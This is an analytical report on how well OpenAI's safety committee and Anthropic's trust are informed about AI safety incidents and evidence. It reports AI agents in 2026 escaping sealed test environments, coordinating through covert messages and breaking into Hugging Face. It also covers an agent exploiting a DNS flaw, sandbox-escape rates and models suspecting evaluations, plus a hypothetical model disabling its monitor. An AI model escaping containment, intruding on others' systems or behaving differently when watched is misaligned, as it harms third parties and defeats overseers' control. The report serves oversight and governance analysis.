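The most serious known test of OpenAI's reporting came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. But agents left each other messages in an internal software storage service, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

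Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They stole some of Hugging Face's internal credentials, copied private code, and gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems.

OpenAI's staff did not know about the break-in while it was happening, but some had seen signs of trouble beforehand. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The dates in the table come from Not For Private Gain and 日本時事新聞.

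| Date in 2026 | What happened | Is the committee known to have been informed? |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents exchanged messages through the storage service. A team noticed during May but did not understand the significance. | Not publicly known |
| June 27 | Staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." | Not publicly known |
| July 4 and 5 | The agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI began treating the crash as a security incident the next day. | Not publicly known |
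| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests after a repair. | Not publicly known |
| A weekend shortly before July 16 | Agents attacked Hugging Face. | Not informed of OpenAI's role, because OpenAI did not know of it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI then realized that its own models were responsible. | Not publicly known |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its models' role and said that the committee would oversee its investigation. | Yes |
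| August 18 | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. | It knew of the incident, but its part in the pause is not publicly known |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its findings. | It was overseeing the investigation, but what it received is not publicly known |

What OpenAI told the committee is "not publicly known," so it may have told the committee everything. For example, someone on the safety team could have phoned Kolter on June 27. *Not For Private Gain* drew on OpenAI's August report but could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. No section heading in OpenAI's technical report mentions the committee or either board.

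The report also contains little of the staff's reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it contained essentially none, unlike a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations. This matters because the advice of June 27 was a safety decision. The people who gave it had no reason to escalate the problem if they thought it was trivial, but if they were worried and someone overruled them, the committee should have wanted to know.

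An earlier report to the committee would not necessarily have helped. The team that saw the messages in May did not understand them, so it might have described them as a harmless oddity. There was also little evidence from automatic monitoring to pass on. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning did not run on these tests.

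July 5 is a better candidate because OpenAI was by then handling the crash as a security incident, so nobody needed unusual insight to see that it deserved attention. If OpenAI had been obliged to report every security incident to the committee within a day, Kolter, who is outside the company's management, would have heard by July 6, the day before the tests resumed. He could have asked what had caused the crash and whether the repair removed the cause or only the symptom, though the committee might still have accepted a reassuring answer.

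The committee was a natural choice to oversee the investigation if managers had kept the warnings from it. But if they had told it in June and it did nothing, it was overseeing a review that should have covered its own conduct. Publishing the date the committee first heard of the warnings would settle the question, and it is hard to see how that date could help an attacker.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired safety researchers who had been involved in the investigation. Three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their firing, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the firings, the committee lost people inside the company who could have told it what the investigation had found.

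### OpenAI's reporting since August

OpenAI has since found problems faster. On September 16 it disclosed six more incidents and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four days later, an agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

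In May, by contrast, staff had noticed the agents' messages, but the tests continued for weeks. Faster detection lets managers report an incident sooner, but it doesn't require them to report it to the committee. As with the summer's incidents, it is not public when the committee heard about the September incident.

OpenAI also announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organizations that study AI models, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results. These assessors could be valuable to the committee if they were free to report to it directly. If their findings reached it only through OpenAI's managers, the committee would have better evidence but would still depend on those managers to get it.

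### What the Trust was told of Anthropic's incidents

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic described three cases from its cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained access to other organizations' systems without permission. Not For Private Gain attributes them to a setup error by an outside vendor, which had left the test environment open to the internet. It describes them as less serious than OpenAI's incident, in which the agents exploited unknown flaws to escape and coordinated on a large scale.

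Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to notice what its models had done, and it could not inform the trustees until it noticed. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's incident was the only one of its kind that the developer had discovered at an early stage, although OpenAI then handled the discovery badly.

There appears to be no public record of when the Trust learned of the incidents or what Anthropic told it. The trustees may have received a full briefing before July 30, or they may have first learned of the incidents from the public announcement. Anthropic's policy would have allowed either, because it required regular briefings on capability tests but set no deadline for a briefing after an accident. The board's right to prompt notice would have applied only if someone had reported a breach of the policy and the report had proved correct, and a vendor's mistake in setting up a test might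 not count as a breach.

The next scheduled document was the August risk report. Anthropic must use these reports to describe noteworthy changes and lapses in its safeguards, and a test environment left open probably qualifies. If so, the trustees should have had a written account within weeks of the announcement.

A written account can still be misleading. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode, who contributed to Not For Private Gain's September report. Calvin says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of the setup error, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals." The company later backed away from the letter. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better but defended the company's overall record.

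It matters to a trustee which explanation is right. If the setup was the whole problem, Anthropic could correct the settings and perhaps change vendors. But an open connection does not make a model break into someone else's computers. If the model would do so whenever it had the chance, the fault might appear elsewhere, and the trustees would have good reason to question the directors about training. It is not known whether Anthropic gave the Trust the same explanation it gave Congress. If it did, the trustees knew about the incidents but had a poor idea of what they meant.

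### METR's questions about Anthropic's risk report

A report written in good faith can also mislead trustees. According to Mowshowitz, METR had questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report by late October, though it agreed that the risk was low.

Methods matter most where a danger is hard to measure, as with the danger that AI will speed up AI development, which Anthropic tracks. Under its policy, a threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, if automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase, and if progress seems likely to accelerate further.

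According to the policy's own list of changes, this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize," so Anthropic's experts could underestimate the acceleration in good faith.

If the estimate were too low, it would mislead the trustees just as much whether the error was honest or deliberate. They could read the whole report and all the internal feedback without noticing it. An outside expert with access to the company's data would be more likely to find the error.

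Since April 29 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, in public or in private, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. It is not public whether the Trust asked for METR's work, but if METR reviewed the report under this procedure, the trustees had approved METR.

The trustees also have some influence over when a review is compulsory. Anthropic must commission one if a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out information that an outside expert would need to judge the risk. The Trust can decide that a report meets the second condition even if the executives and the board disagree.

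Outside reviews still come late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. If the report is wrong, executives may already have acted on it by the time the trustees find out.

Anthropic says it is trying to have reviews finished before its reports go to the board and the Trust, and that it may later require this. The trustees would then receive the company's estimate together with the reviewer's objections. The executives would still decide based on the unreviewed version unless they also waited for the review.

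## Whether members can understand technical safety evidence

An outside review of a risk report helps the trustees only if they can follow the argument between the reviewer and the company. Two members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Kolter and Christiano, could probably follow it without help. Anthropic's Trust has a physicist who should be good at judging measurements, but no trustee whose field is AI safety.

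### The people who read the evidence

| Member | Body | Field | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trust (chair) | Global health | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Trust | National security | Runs the Center for a New American Security |
| Ben Bernanke | Trust | Economics | Fellow at the Brookings Institution |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trust | Astrophysics | Professor at Harvard |
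| Zico Kolter | Committee (chair) | Machine learning | Professor at Carnegie Mellon |
| Paul Christiano | Committee | AI alignment | Adviser to the US government's AI testing center |
| Paul Nakasone | Committee | Cybersecurity | Director of OpenAI Group |
| Adam D'Angelo | Committee, probably | Software | Runs the website Quora; director of OpenAI Group |
| Nicole Seligman | Committee, probably | Law | Director of OpenAI Group |

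The last two entries are inferred. OpenAI (2024) first appointed Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman to the committee, and Nakasone joined a few weeks later. When Kolter became chair that September, OpenAI named D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. In November 2025 the committee still had four members, and Fortune (2025) reported that the three besides Kolter also sat on the OpenAI board.

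The Trust's membership changed more than the committee's did in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was joining. Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism left at the same time. Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, so he knew the policy debate well, but he stayed only until August. Bernanke joined in July and Stubbs in October.

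In 2023, Anthropic described a Trust with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the company's prospectus still lists those four fields. The present trustees cover the last three reasonably well. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trustees' experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics," which leaves out AI safety. Christiano had that expertise in the original group, but Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs all came from other fields.

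Stubbs comes closest. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, a result that depended on measuring faint supernovae and ruling out more ordinary explanations for their faintness, such as dust. According to Kahn, Stubbs has also written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted research when a model can give different answers to the same question. Anyone who tests a model for dangerous behavior has the same problem.

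The directors do not obviously make up for what the trustees lack. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Neither is an AI researcher. Liddell is a former White House official, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, so he must be used to reading safety data from clinical trials.

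On the OpenAI side, Kolter has led Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and his research includes ways to trick models into ignoring their safety training. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training models to behave as people want, and the OpenAI Foundation says he has worked on evaluating frontier models for the government. Either could read raw test results and form an opinion without the company's help.

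Little is public about how much time these people spend on the work. Anthropic pays the trustees "only for their time and service," but its announcement of Bernanke's appointment doesn't state the amount or the expected hours. The Foundation's announcement about Christiano doesn't mention pay or hours. Not For Private Gain describes everyone on the committee as part-time.

Suppose a trustee spends two days a month on Anthropic. If risk reports come out quarterly, the trustee has six days per quarter to read the report, attend all the briefings and help search for a new director. A specialist could find the weak point in a long report within that time, but a newcomer might spend most of it learning the technical terms.

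### What a reader has to do

Overseers first have to notice that a question matters, and technical knowledge helps with this but isn't enough. The OpenAI staff who saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 were experts but missed the significance. People who work with a system every day get used to its oddities, so an outsider who asks why the agents were exchanging messages at all may do better than an engineer.

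Generalists find it harder to ask for the right evidence. A trustee who asks whether a model is safe will get a well-written summary. A specialist would ask for the full records of the 30 worst test runs and the instructions the testers gave the model, because those could show whether that summary was fair.

Judging the method also requires a specialist, although much of it is ordinary science. Stubbs doesn't need a background in AI to ask how many times the testers ran each task or whether they chose their measure of success before seeing the results. He would need help with questions specific to language models, such as whether a model's written reasoning reflects what determines its behavior.

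The hardest part of evaluating technical safety evidence is noticing what the company left out, which requires knowing what a careful laboratory would have tested. A member who spots a missing test must also be willing to embarrass the people who left it out, which is easier if the member's career doesn't depend on them.

The decision itself calls mainly for judgment, because the evidence will rarely be conclusive before a launch. The overseers must decide how much risk to accept and whether to wait for another test. Bernanke's years at the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis are good preparation for acting on incomplete information, although he had hundreds of economists to advise him there.

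### Reading the Mythos 5.2 sandbox score

In November 2026 Anthropic published test results for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Testers placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5.

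A trustee who saw only these numbers would reasonably conclude that Anthropic had made the new model much safer than Mythos 5. The drop of more than 90% is far too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size. The difference of 0.2 percentage points from Opus 5.5 means almost nothing, because it could easily arise by chance with 1,000 scenarios for each model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases in its test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so a model that recognizes one has a reason to behave well during it.

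The two figures come from different tests and shouldn't simply be combined. But a trustee can see what is at stake by supposing that the 96% also applied in the sandbox. In 1,000 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would then have suspected a test in 960 but not in the other 40, and it would have gone outside the sandbox in 31.

If suspicion made no difference to the model's behavior, about one of those 31 scenarios would be among the 40 it took to be real. But all 31 could be among them, in which case the model would have gone outside in 78% of the scenarios it took to be real, and the overall score would still be 3.1%. The overall score and the 96% are not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

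So the first figure shows only that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of this sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did. It is still uncertain how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, because there may be very few scenarios that would answer the question.

This doesn't mean that the model was pretending, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Mythos 5 may also have suspected tests often. If it did, and still broke out 39% of the time, suspicion alone would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

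A specialist would know how to narrow the uncertainty. Anthropic could split the sandbox results by whether the model's output mentioned a test, though this would miss any suspicion the model did not write down. Researchers can also try to suppress the internal activity associated with suspecting a test and see whether the model breaks out more often. Records from ordinary use would also help if they included enough situations in which the model could gain by breaking a rule.

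According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and that this made its real-world behavior harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. Noticing the problem took no special skill, because Anthropic pointed it out. The trustees' job would be to ask what evidence justified the low rating despite the model's suspicion, and to judge the answer.

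The order of publication could have made this harder. Anthropic published the sandbox score in November and the institute published its figure in December, so trustees who relied on public documents would have seen the reassuring number first. Anthropic may have known the institute's result much earlier, since the institute had tested a pre-release version.

### Staff and advisers

A good staff could do much of this reading for busy overseers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but it made its first full-time hire only in March and had no chief executive.

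Taylor's trial testimony supports the same conclusion. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and indicated that it had no staff for AI safety research, saying it was "not a research organization." This doesn't rule out a few analysts who read the company's research without doing their own, but if the committee had had such a team, it would have been natural for Taylor to mention it.

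The Foundation's hires include Wojciech Zaremba, a computer scientist who runs its grants for resilience to AI. He would understand the evidence and could be useful to the committee, but he co-founded OpenAI, so he would not be the most independent choice.

The Foundation can afford to hire technical specialists. Its stake in OpenAI Group was worth close to $200 billion in September, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Ten specialists at $500,000 each would cost 0.5% of that $1 billion. The Support and Services Agreement should let the Foundation borrow company employees free of charge, but it would do better to hire its own for oversight. According to Not For Private Gain, the California memorandum already lets the state's Attorney General retain experts at the Foundation's expense, which could happen before the Foundation has any of its own.

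Whether the Trust has staff is harder to establish. Anthropic's announcements of Cuéllar and Bernanke mention no employees or technical advisers working for the trustees, and neither does loops's description of the Trust. This is weak evidence that it has none, because the Trust does not have to make public filings, as loops notes.

The trustees can get help by asking Anthropic for resources or requesting an outside review of a risk report. But a review covers only one document at one time, and the trustees also need someone who can tell them, week to week, when a briefing has left out something important.

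### Generalists or specialists

Anthropic justifies appointing generalists by arguing that AI will affect much more than technology. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said the Trust needed people who understood AI's role in competition between nations. Daniela Amodei hoped Bernanke would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. A Trust made up entirely of machine-learning researchers would handle these subjects badly.

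The Trust's main power, choosing directors, also suits generalists, because trustees have to judge whether a candidate will ask hard questions and stand up to a chief executive. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, calling the selection of the trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." An excellent engineer might not have the character a trustee needs.

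But trustees also have to judge whether the directors they chose are doing well, which requires understanding the company's safety record. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." That seems right, because the trustees look well qualified to notice when an executive is being evasive, but less qualified to notice when an evaluation is misleading if the person presenting it sincerely believes in it.

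People usually worry that specialists are too close to the industry they oversee. AI safety is a small field, and Christiano has worked for OpenAI, served as an Anthropic trustee and advised the government. He doesn't seem complacent, though. In his statement on joining the board, he put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI by results they could verify.

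Generalists can lack independence too. Cuéllar came from law and public service, and he left the Trust for a senior job at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the two members with the most relevant expertise, Kolter and Christiano, are the only two who do not sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, worried about the directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

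Research on ordinary companies gives some support for appointing specialists. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) examined 702 appointments to the board committees that oversee company accounts. Share prices rose when companies appointed directors with accounting experience, but not when they appointed directors with broader financial experience. Investors apparently thought the expertise had to match the task. By the same reasoning, a career in economics or global health would not substitute for knowing how to read a safety evaluation. However, the study measured investors' expectations, not how many errors the new directors caught.

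In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and performed worse during it. The experts may have shared their industry's confidence in its methods. An AI safety specialist who has spent years designing evaluations could similarly place too much trust in those evaluations.

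Part-time oversight has a mixed record. Fich and Shivdasani's *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006) found that companies where most outside directors held at least three board seats were less profitable and less likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. But Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan's *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2013) found that busy boards added value at newly listed companies, probably because such companies need well-connected advisers. Anthropic, which listed its shares on November 19, may well benefit from the trustees' advice. The first study is more relevant to the Trust's role as a check, although it counted board seats, not full-time jobs like Shah's and Fontaine's.

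None of this research concerns AI companies, and all of it is correlational. It still fits the Mythos example, which suggests that a group of overseers needs at least one person who can examine an evaluation critically and in detail, and several who will not defer to that person too easily.

Part-time experts can do demanding technical work if they have concentrated time for it. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology. Most members have university jobs, but they set aside several weeks each summer to study hard problems together. The trustees could similarly set aside time before a major release to study the test records together and question the testers.

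They should also give the Trust's empty fifth seat to an AI safety researcher. That researcher would have a lot of influence over four colleagues who could not check the researcher's work, so the Trust should also ask Anthropic to pay for two or three analysts, chosen by the trustees and answerable only to them.

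## Security and secrecy limits on what members may see

A security officer may refuse to give test logs to a trustee, even one who can understand them and has an analyst to help. Neither the lawyers' account of Anthropic's contract with its trustees nor the California memorandum mentions a right to withhold information from overseers on security grounds, but either company might still claim one. For classified government work, federal law bars companies from sharing secrets with people who lack clearance, whatever the company has agreed to.

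### Whether a security rule can override the agreements

Morley and colleagues' examples of grounds for refusal do not include security, trade secrets or classified work. If Anthropic's contract does allow refusal on security grounds, the company could withhold many of the documents that matter most in an argument about safety. The trust agreement it filed in October may show whether the contract allows this.

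The California Attorney General's memorandum has no exception for security, clearances or need to know. Kolter "will receive" the safety information that goes to OpenAI Group's board, and paragraph 10 does not require a security officer's consent. The closest provision to an exception is the requirement to preserve the value of intellectual property, which affects how the company gives access. The unpublished contracts could contain other exceptions.

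OpenAI Group would have trouble adding an exception through internal policy. A new rule on who may see test results is a security practice on any ordinary reading, so the company would apparently need the Safety and Security Committee's approval to withhold them from the committee. Anthropic's trustees have no known right to approve the company's internal security rules.

Neither company needs an exception to take sensible precautions, such as asking Kolter or Shah to read a document in a locked room without a phone.

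### The companies' need-to-know rules

What the companies have published about their need-to-know rules mostly concerns model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. When Anthropic announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorize access to the weights. In a June 2024 description of its research infrastructure, OpenAI said it gave staff only the access their work requires and required more than one person to approve access to weights.

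Neither account sets out a rule for trustees, directors or committee members. The companies wrote these rules to stop thieves and careless or disloyal employees, so they probably didn't intend to exclude overseers, but the omission could still have that effect. An Anthropic engineer who gets a trustee's request for a file must decide whether overseeing the company counts as work that requires it, and refusing is safer for the engineer. Each company could prevent this by naming its overseers in its policy.

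### Seven kinds of secret

Overseers rarely need every detail of a secret, but for some secrets a summary is a poor substitute.

| Secret | Why companies restrict it | What overseers need | What a summary can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief could run the model without its safeguards | Tests of the model and evidence of how well the company protects it, not a copy | That testers used a different version from the one due for release |
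| Training methods | Rivals could copy them | A description of what the method rewards, and the details if a specialist asks | That training taught the model to pass the safety tests |
| Results on unreleased models | They reveal the company's progress and plans | The results themselves, with full records of the worst cases | A severe failure inside a good average |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Attackers could use a software flaw before anyone fixes it | Severity, dates and who knows, not instructions for an attack | A long delay in warning the software's owner |
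| Customer data | The company has promised confidentiality | Usually a redacted record | A cause that lies in the customer's own files |
| Legally privileged advice | Sharing it too widely could expose it in a lawsuit | The facts, and the advice itself if directors relied on it | How strongly the lawyers warned the board |
| Classified government work | Federal law forbids sharing it with uncleared people | At least one cleared member who can see the original | That a problem exists at all |

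Model weights are the easiest information to justify withholding from trustees. A trustee would learn nothing from opening the file, and a thief who copied it from the trustee's laptop would have the whole model.

Test results are harder to summarize fairly. Suppose an unreleased model passes 49 of a company's 50 safety tests every time and always fails the other. The average failure rate of 2% sounds reassuring, but if the failed test checks whether the model copies itself to outside computers, the trustees need to see that result on its own.

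A summary of a vulnerability can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in hospital software on March 1, and the company tells the software's maker on April 19. "We found one severe flaw and reported it" is true, but it omits the seven weeks in which someone else could have found and used the flaw. Given the two dates, the committee could judge the delay without learning how to exploit the flaw.

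In both examples, the person who prepares the summary decides what the overseers won't see. It helps if that person doesn't answer to the managers whose work the summary describes.

### The evidence METR could not publish

METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much a company can withhold from a published assessment. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

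In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the version given to readers. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

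METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

The missing evidence matters because the published data are consistent with a wide range of estimates. METR's main benchmark analysis put the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Its staff also relied on evidence the public can't see, but they still would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't check how they got from the benchmark estimates to "about twice". METR acknowledged, in words Brinsa quotes, that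 readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that outsiders could not easily check METR's work without the missing evidence. Brinsa reports that he still defended the redactions, because rivals could use the commercially sensitive details to speed up their own research. This reason is serious, because if the evidence described a technique that doubled the pace of research, publishing it might double the pace at several companies, and METR's warning would have made the problem worse.

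Anthropic's risk report also had a public and a private version. In the public version, from August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses the same factor of two, and METR thought the company might already have crossed that threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A trustee with only the public version would not have known that Anthropic shared this doubt.

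Anthropic has been less restrictive at other times. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Opus 4.6 and received five passages that the public version left out and answers to more than two dozen questions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked in October from the internal risk report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. The November redactions were probably so heavy because the subject was the company's research methods and progress, which rivals would most like to know about.

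### Whether the trustees and directors saw the evidence

The redactions show only what Anthropic kept from the public, since a company can black out parts of a document for the public and still give its trustees a full copy. In an ordinary example, Rijo reports that Anthropic's share-offering exhibits omit the price of each unit of chips and the amounts of computing capacity behind Amazon's funding, under a federal rule that lets companies leave out private details that aren't material. These redactions don't prevent a trustee from asking for the figures.

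There appears to be no public record that the Trust or Anthropic's board received METR's full assessment, or that Anthropic refused to give it to them.

The trustees probably received the private version of the August risk report. Anthropic must send them its risk reports, and they have the power to decide whether a public version leaves out too much for an outside expert, which would be hard to do without knowing what was missing. This is an inference from how the policy works, since no trustee has described reading the report.

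The policy doesn't require Anthropic to send the trustees outside experts' comments, such as METR's assessment, but the trustees could request the assessment under their contract. It contains no obvious customer information, and sending an existing file takes almost no effort, so neither ground for refusal that the lawyers named would apply. Anthropic would need another ground, such as trade secrets. A director could demand the same file under section 220(d), since it bears on how the board should manage the company's main risk.

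The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has already tried to get the withheld material. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

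Byrne (2026) answered the same day with a narrower request, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He recognized the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee doing essential scrutiny.

Byrne is right that publishing a document is different from showing it to a few members of Parliament in confidence. In the second case, a rival can't copy a research method unless one of the members leaks it. Anthropic's stated reason is therefore a good one for redacting the website, but it is weaker as a reason for refusing Byrne.

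It would be weaker still against the trustees, who have a contract that entitles them to information, hold no Anthropic stock, and choose most of the board. Byrne's committee has no such contract and no role in choosing the board, and it answers to a foreign legislature that might want to publish what it finds. Anthropic's refusal to send Byrne the report is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse Shah.

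### Classified government work

The US industrial security rule, 32 CFR part 117, covers companies that handle classified information for the government. Such a company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's determination that it may access classified information up to a particular level. Its senior manager and the officials in charge of its security must hold personal clearances. The government decides which other directors and officers need them, and the company must formally exclude the rest from access to classified information.

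A board excludes a director by passing a resolution that names the person and affirms that they will not have access to the classified information. The resolution must also affirm that their position does not allow them to harm the company's work on classified contracts. A parent organization must obtain a clearance at least as high as its subsidiary's, or the organizations must formally exclude the parent.

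Neither the Trust nor the Foundation is an obvious parent under this rule, which is based on ownership of a majority of a company's voting securities. The Trust's one share votes only on the Anthropic directors that the Trust elects. If votes on ordinary stockholder business are the measure, the founders' company is the likelier parent of Anthropic, because its single share was to carry 50.1% of those votes, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The Foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI Group's equity when the restructuring closed, but it appoints every director, so officials could reasonably treat it as a controlling body.

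The rule probably applies to both companies, or did in the past. In June 2025, Anthropic announced models for US agencies that work with classified information, and in February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Employees who handle classified information in that work need clearances through a cleared company. But a cleared contractor can run a model on its own systems without showing the developer anything classified, so selling the model does not prove that the developer has a facility clearance. There appears to be no public record of the Trust or the Foundation being cleared or formally excluded.

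Excluding the Foundation would be awkward because its committee can halt a release and its board can remove the directors who signed a classified contract. It would be hard to affirm truthfully that people with those powers could not harm the company's performance of the contract. The government might accept a promise not to use those powers on classified work, but the committee would then be giving up part of its job.

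Some members have probably held clearances before:

- Paul Nakasone, a retired general, ran the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, so he must have held a high one.
- Richard Fontaine worked at the National Security Council, where staff ordinarily need a clearance. Shah cited his "extensive national security experience" in Anthropic's announcement of his appointment.
- Christopher Stubbs belongs to JASON, some of whose work is classified. Kahn's account of his appointment doesn't mention a clearance.

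There is less evidence that Kolter or Shah has held a security clearance. A past clearance would not be enough, because a member would need current eligibility and would have to need the particular information for official work.

Suppose the Pentagon tests an OpenAI model in a classified exercise, and the model switches off the software that monitors it. OpenAI Group briefs only its cleared directors, including Nakasone. He sits on the Safety and Security Committee but can't tell Kolter, its chair, what happened. Kolter's right to the board's safety information doesn't help, because a state agreement can't authorize anyone to disclose classified federal information.

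The committee could then approve a public release of the same model while one member knew a reason to stop it. Nakasone could vote against the release without explaining why, but the others could outvote him. He could also ask the government to approve an unclassified sentence such as "the model disabled its monitoring in a test," which would give the committee enough to demand its own tests. It would be better to get Kolter a security clearance before anything goes wrong, because the background investigation can take months.

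### How many people should know

Security officers have good reasons to share secrets with few people. Telling five more people a secret that ten already know makes it noticeably less safe. Overseers are also prominent, so foreign intelligence services can easily identify them, and most have other jobs, where they use computers that Anthropic and OpenAI don't control.

But many of these secrets already circulate much more widely. If 500 employees can see the results on an unreleased model, adding five trustees increases the number of people who might leak them by 1%. Anthropic also announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess, and the trustees hold none either. It would be strange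 to trust METR with the evidence but withhold it from the trustees, who choose the directors.

As a security officer could point out, specialists may well handle secrets more carefully than a trustee who reads a report on a train. That is a reason to make the trustee read the report at Anthropic's office rather than to withhold it.

The main argument against excluding overseers is that the most sensitive information is often the most worrying. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is valuable to rivals because it shows them how to go faster, and that acceleration is also what alarms people. A rule that withheld anything useful to competitors would therefore keep some of the most worrying information from overseers.

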